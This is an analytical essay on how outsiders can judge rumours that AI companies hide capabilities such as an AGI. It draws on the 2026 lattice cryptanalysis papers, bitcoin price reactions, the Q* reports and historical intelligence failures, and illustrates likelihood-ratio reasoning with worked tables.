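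Anthropic published the papers that evening. They concern lattice cryptography, which relies on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to resist future quantum computers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the main claim is an algorithm that a quantum computer could use against some of these problems. If *n* is the size of each component in the system and the number of components is fixed, the work it needs grows roughly like this:

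n^(c × log n), where c is a constant

This growth is much slower than cryptographers had expected. In an invented example, n^(log₂ n) and 2^(n/4) both equal 2^64 when *n* is 256, but when *n* is 1,024, the first is 2^100 and the second is 2^256. An attack whose running time grew like the first would therefore be vastly faster on large systems.

The real algorithm is useless at the sizes people use. CIRG estimates that breaking even the weakest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so they avoid the growth in *n* that favours the new algorithm. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's security systems but slightly lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice they use.

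Even experts can struggle to judge such results quickly. In *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, Schneier (2024) warned that nobody had reviewed an earlier paper claiming a still more powerful quantum attack on lattices. The paper's author withdrew the claim eight days after posting it, when other researchers found an error. An engineer quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* points out that nobody can test these attacks by running them, because the necessary computers don't exist.

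On Wednesday the NSA told the agencies that run national security systems to upgrade their encryption. It called discoveries by AI companies and possible advances in quantum computing a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Given that warning, the head of one cryptocurrency firm was too hasty when he dismissed the whole affair as a "nothingburger" after the papers came out (The Block, *'A complete nothingburger'*, 2026). In a joint statement the same Wednesday, however, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

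Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that each had discovered flaws in encryption that the internet relies on, while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical and have been there from the start. They are unrelated to the lattice papers, don't affect the new standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The Financial Times reported that the findings had not broken RSA-2048, the common version of RSA.

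In one confirmed case, OpenAI, Anthropic and the government together kept an AI capability from the public for weeks at least. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that, before the rumours began, the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request by 4 December. If the report is accurate, the government first responded to an alarming discovery with a request that the public could not have seen.

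The rumours had the right company and subject but the wrong result, so people who believed them were wrong about RSA. The rumours may have been a garbled version of the real secret, or they may have come entirely from hints about the lattice papers. People who concluded on Monday night that nothing was being hidden were also wrong.

### What the price of bitcoin revealed

Bitcoin owners prove that they own their coins with elliptic-curve cryptography, an older method that the new standards are meant to replace. Early on 3 December (UTC), Matthew Prince, head of the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been told about something important. He advised people to assume that it affected RSA and elliptic-curve systems. Bitcoin was trading at $59,382 at the time, and nine and a half hours later it reached $50,823, a fall of 14%.

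Given its timing, Prince's post doesn't fully explain bitcoin's fall. Exame's *O CEO da Cloudflare derrubou o bitcoin de propósito* (2026) describes a minute-by-minute analysis by BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, which found that the price barely moved for the first 52 minutes. The analysts thought forced sales by investors who had borrowed money were a better-supported cause. Bitcoin had also dropped from more than $87,000 in late September to under $62,000 on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, according to CryptoPotato's *Was Anthropic's IPO the Real Reason Behind Bitcoin's November Crash?*. Some analysts blamed the share sale itself for drawing money away. A trader who took the slide as a sign of a secret breakthrough could not have separated that cause from the others.

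BeInCrypto also found that 2,900 bitcoins from 2009 and 2010 moved after the warnings. A thief who could break the cryptography might take these coins, because their owners' public keys were exposed. But the coins went to addresses that hide the keys, and nobody had spent them by the time of the analysis. The owners were probably protecting themselves, though the records can't rule out theft.

### The Q* reports

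OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The day before, he had told a conference that he had recently been in the room when researchers pushed "the frontier of discovery forward". The board gave no details, and people online speculated that OpenAI had built AGI and that the directors had panicked.

On 22 November, just after OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back, Reuters seemed to supply the missing evidence. It reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity, and it linked this to a project called Q*. Some staff thought Q* might be a breakthrough on the way to AGI, and they were optimistic about its future because it could solve mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never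 received one.

| Claim in November 2023 | What emerged later | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Q* existed | Altman called the report an "unfortunate leak" | 1 week |
| It could reason better about mathematics | Reuters linked it to a project called Strawberry, which OpenAI released as the model o1 | Just under 10 months |
| It was AGI, or nearly | o1 was a major advance but far from AGI | Just under 10 months |
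| The board dismissed Altman over it | A law firm's review blamed a loss of trust and ruled out safety concerns | Almost 4 months |

OpenAI hired the law firm and published only a summary of the review, so it didn't convince everyone. Better evidence came in 2025, when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in a lawsuit. He had voted to remove Altman, and "What did Ilya see?" had become a popular joke about secret AGI. He described a 52-page memo he had written for the directors, which accused Altman of a pattern of lying. The public didn't learn this for almost two years.

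The leak was good evidence of a real capability. OpenAI said that o1 solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for its earlier model GPT-4o. An outsider who guessed in 2023 that OpenAI had found a better way to make models reason would have been right, about ten months before the company announced o1. But the dismissal and the leak mostly had separate causes, so it was a mistake to treat them as evidence of the same dramatic secret.

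### Using a capability without showing it

A hidden capability is worth little until somebody uses it, and many of the most valuable uses affect other people. A company can't make money from a new drug without selling it. It could claim that its human chemists designed the drug, but a long run of such successes would be hard to explain.

Bitcoin is an extreme example. Coins worth about $100 billion, which probably belong to its inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, are particularly poorly protected, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday*. Someone who could break that protection could take the coins, but every transfer would appear on a public ledger, and the price would probably collapse before the thief could sell more than a small part of them.

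A spy agency could use the same kind of breakthrough to read messages it had already intercepted, without leaving a trace. The NSA warns that foreign adversaries are storing encrypted data now to read later. Current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA has spent recent months testing encryption standards with AI and is closely guarding the results.

Acting on intelligence also risks revealing its source. During the Second World War, the British learned the routes of Axis supply ships from decoded messages. Before attacking a ship, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft for its crew to see, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft and not suspect the codebreakers.

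Sometimes a secret lasts despite a careless disclosure. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments. In 1986 President Reagan publicly described Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin nightclub, which suggested that the United States could read Libya's codes. Some customers became suspicious, but others went on buying the machines. The CIA kept the company until 2018, and journalists published the full story in 2020.

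A company that used an AGI only for its own AI research could stay nearly as inconspicuous as a spy agency. Its released models would improve faster than before, unless it held them back. But several companies' models are already improving quickly, and those companies all say that AI is helping.

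## How reliable are outside judgements of hidden capability?

Intelligence analysts looking for secret weapons have long had to rely on signs as ambiguous as those of a hidden AGI. Official reviews have examined some of their best-known judgements.

| Case | What American analysts judged | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet long-range missiles, 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 | 25 at most |
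| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s and 1980s | A banned programme probably existed | It did, on a far larger scale than they thought |
| India's nuclear tests, 1998 | No test soon | Five explosions in May |
| Iraq's weapons, 2002 | Active nuclear, chemical and biological programmes | No active programmes |
| Syria's reactor, 2007 | A reactor almost ready to run | Correct |

People remember these cases mostly because the analysts got them wrong, so the table can't show how often analysts are wrong in general. It is more useful for seeing how people with satellites, spies and large budgets overestimated some capabilities and underestimated others.

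### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American analysts soon concluded that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. They later lowered their forecast to the 140 to 200 launchers in the table. In September 1961 they cut the figure to between 10 and 25, which was still somewhat high, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

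The analysts knew the missile well, because they had monitored its test flights and photographed the test range. They had very little evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union was making or where it was putting them. They reasoned that it intended to build a lot of them, because it could and stood to gain so much from them. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first model while they worked on a better one.

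In the spring of 1960, specialists from several agencies searched for Soviet launch sites and found only one in operation, the test range at Tyuratam. The official forecast hardly changed that year. The forecasters thought that a lack of firm evidence of deployment "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment". This was reasonable, since they couldn't watch most of the country, but they could have lowered the forecast somewhat without treating the search as conclusive. Photographs, intercepted signals and secret sources settled the question in late 1961, according to an essay by the CIA (1975).

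British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and made better estimates of the long-range missiles. But they did poorly on the shorter-range ones, so their assumptions weren't better in general.

### Anthrax and medicine

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory, but some eminent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned how big it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in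 1989.

The usual explanation for the failure is that a plant for growing anthrax looks much like a plant for making vaccines. Many experts also doubted that biological weapons had much military value, so they saw little reason for the Soviet Union to cheat. An AGI trained in an ordinary data centre would also be hard to spot, because the site would look much like any other data centre.

### India's nuclear tests

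American satellites spotted preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran in late 1995. The United States confronted India with what it knew, and India did not test. But the warning taught Indian officials what the satellites were looking for. In 1998 they had crews work at night and put the heavy equipment back in its usual place by dawn, as Robert Clark (2021) describes. They also hid the shafts under netting. Researchers who publish their methods for finding data centres face the same problem, because owners can use those methods to work out what to hide.

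India's new governing party had campaigned on making the country a nuclear power. In his review for the CIA of the failure to predict India's 1998 nuclear tests, Admiral David Jeremiah found that officials had expected the party to behave like a Western one and become more cautious in office. Only one analyst regularly worked on the subject. After the tests, Jeremiah had ten analysts study it for about five days. They found signs of the preparations, but similar activity had gone on at the site for years. Tenet, the CIA's director, said in his *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence* (1998), "We did not get it right. Period." Jeremiah thought American failings and Indian secrecy were about equally to blame.

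In this case the analysts already knew that India could build a bomb. They misjudged its intentions, although the governing party had stated them publicly.

### Iraq, and one man's story

In November 1990, American analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they discovered it had been much closer to having one. They concluded, correctly, that Iraq was good at hiding things, and this made them too ready to believe in 2002 that it was still hiding them.

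The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) found that US intelligence agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The commission's *Case Study* gives a detailed account.

The main evidence for a nuclear programme was that Iraq was buying strong aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, largely because the tubes could be used that way. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

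The evidence for chemical weapons came mainly from satellite photographs of tanker trucks. Analysts inferred that the trucks were moving chemical weapons, that Iraq must therefore have issued the weapons to its forces, and that it must have restarted production. If each inference had an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, all three would be right only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). According to *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004), the Senate Intelligence Committee called this kind of reasoning "layering" because analysts based each new judgement on the previous one without carrying over its uncertainty.

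The analysts also thought that the trucks had become busier in the spring of 2002. But the United States had just started photographing the places where such trucks were much more often, which may account for at least part of the increase. Similarly, an AI company that becomes the subject of a rumour will look more suspicious simply because more people are watching it. If outsiders watch for 20 suspicious signs, and each has a 10% chance of appearing in a given year for innocent reasons, they should expect to see two, and the chance of seeing at least one is 88%.

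Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* quotes the commission's finding that reliance on him was the "primary reason" for the error on biological weapons. His reports also swayed some chemical weapons analysts, who had been coming to think that Iraq had little left to hide. The reports convinced them that a country concealing one kind of weapon was probably concealing another. A policymaker who read both assessments would have thought that each supported the other.

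Even honest insiders could have misled an investigator. Iraqi generals believed there was a plan for using chemical weapons, though they knew nothing about it themselves. Employees of an AI company could also sincerely believe another team had built an AGI.

Saddam Hussein also had a reason to seem better armed than he was. He got rid of the weapons to get sanctions lifted, but went on obstructing the inspectors to look strong at home and abroad. AI companies have a milder version of this incentive, since a rumour that they have AGI could attract investors and staff.

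### How they found the Syrian reactor

American agencies had hints from about 2001 that North Korean nuclear specialists were working with Syria. By 2005 they knew roughly where, and they searched satellite images and found a large, unidentified building near the Euphrates at Al Kibar. The images showed none of the usual features of a reactor, such as a large power supply, heavy ventilation or a cooling system.

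In the spring of 2007 the agencies obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building. According to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite images, and compared the reactor's tubes with those at a North Korean plant. The ground and satellite images came from different sources and agreed on details that would have been hard to forge. Israel bombed the building on 6 September, before the reactor had run. International inspectors concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

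The officials stated their confidence in each conclusion separately. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that it was for weapons, because they hadn't found the other parts of a weapons programme. They still believed it was for weapons, since they could think of no other use for it. One official said they had learned from earlier experience to distinguish evidence from assessment.

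This is the most encouraging case, but it took about six years from the start of construction to reach a firm answer. Officials briefed 22 members of Congress in autumn 2007 but did not tell the public until the following April, partly because they feared publicity would push Syria to retaliate. An outside specialist responded to the news with "Well, finally, some evidence" in Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008).

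### What each sign of an AGI is worth

The table gives each main indicator a rough likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the indicator if there is a hidden AGI divided by the probability of seeing it if there isn't. The figures are illustrative guesses, because there are no known cases of hidden AGI to measure them from.

| Indicator | What it might show | Commonest innocent explanation | Rough ratio |
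|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers stop publishing | A discovery they can't discuss | Commercial secrecy | 1.1 |
| Unusual share trading | Insiders expect news | An ordinary investment strategy | 1.1 |
| Chips or power that nobody can account for | A secret training run | Private customers, smuggling | 1.2 |
| Much tighter security | Something new to steal | Fear of ordinary theft | 1.5 |
| A sudden, costly change of plan | Knowledge of what is coming | Public progress elsewhere | 2 |
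| Released models pull far ahead | An AGI is helping to build them | Better research or more chips | 2 |
| Verified results that nobody can explain | A powerful unreleased system | A system that is good at one subject | 2 |
| An unnamed employee says the company has AGI | Direct knowledge | Exaggeration or misunderstanding | 3 |
| Independent testers find that a model can do nearly any job | The AGI itself | Badly chosen tests | 50 |

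Most of the ratios are low because frontier developers nearly always have a better model than the one they sell. A remarkable proof might be strong evidence of an unreleased model but only weak evidence that the model is an AGI. Only the last indicator is direct evidence of the capability, like the photographs from inside the Syrian building.

### Combining the signs

Suppose an outsider initially assigns a 5% chance to a particular developer having an undisclosed AGI, which is odds of 1 to 19, or 0.053. Four signs then appear, and the outsider multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio for each. These numbers are illustrative too.

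| Observation | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.053 | 5% |
| The company greatly tightens its security | 1.5 | 0.079 | 7% |
| Its released models pull far ahead | 2 | 0.158 | 14% |
| A newspaper quotes an unnamed employee who says it has AGI | 3 | 0.474 | 32% |
| A well-known scientist hints at the same thing | 3 | 1.421 | 59% |

The last step counts the scientist's hint as new evidence. If she was only repeating what the same employee had told her, she would have dropped the hint whether the employee was right or wrong, so it has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 32%. If she had also questioned the employee and seen some of the system's work, the hint might have a ratio of 1.5, which would give 42%. If the employee had invented the story, as Curveball did, neither report would count and the probability would fall back to 14%.

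Outsiders often can't tell whether two reports share a source, because journalists protect their sources and people online rarely mention theirs. When in doubt, it is safer to count similar claims as one.

The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. An outsider who counted the two reports as one would move from 1% to 8%, or from 20% to 69%. Two people who interpreted every sign the same way could therefore disagree about whether the company probably had an AGI.

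The calculation must also include signs against a hidden AGI, because someone who counts only the suspicious signs will nearly always end up too confident. If the company was still hiring human researchers as fast as ever, and a company with a hidden AGI was half as likely to do this as one without, the 32% would drop to 19%.

### Why "they would hide it" isn't evidence

When nobody can find a sign of a hidden AGI, people sometimes reply that this is just what we should expect, because the company would hide it. The reply explains why the lack of signs doesn't prove much, but it can't make an AGI more likely. Suppose that a company with a hidden AGI would let slip some noticeable sign within a year 30% of the time, and a company without one would produce a similar sign 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a year without a sign is:

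0.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.78

This lowers a 5% probability to 3.9%. If the company hid its work so well that a sign was no more likely with an AGI than without one, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 5%. Better concealment makes the absence of signs weaker evidence against an AGI, but doesn't make it evidence for one. If finding a sign would raise the probability, not finding it must lower the probability at least slightly. The analysts who worked on Iraq broke this rule when they counted both the tubes and Iraq's innocent explanation of them as support for a nuclear programme.

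Visible acts of concealment are different because they are themselves evidence. After the Israeli attack, Syria covered the wreckage with tarpaulins, blew up what was left of the building and buried it. It would have had little reason to do that if the building had been a warehouse.

The strongest evidence against a hidden AGI would be a report from independent evaluators who had tested every internal model on a wide range of work and found that the best one fell well short. They would also need to account for nearly all of the company's computing, to rule out a model it had kept from them. Weaker evidence would be a rival overtaking the company and staying ahead for a year, or the company continuing to pay many people to do work that an AGI could do more cheaply. A determined company might fake the last two, but it would give up much of the benefit of having an AGI.

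Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior manager of the Soviet biological weapons programme, had long assumed that the United States was secretly running a programme like his own, although it had publicly given up such weapons in 1969. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation that inspected American sites and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report that the Americans had a programme.
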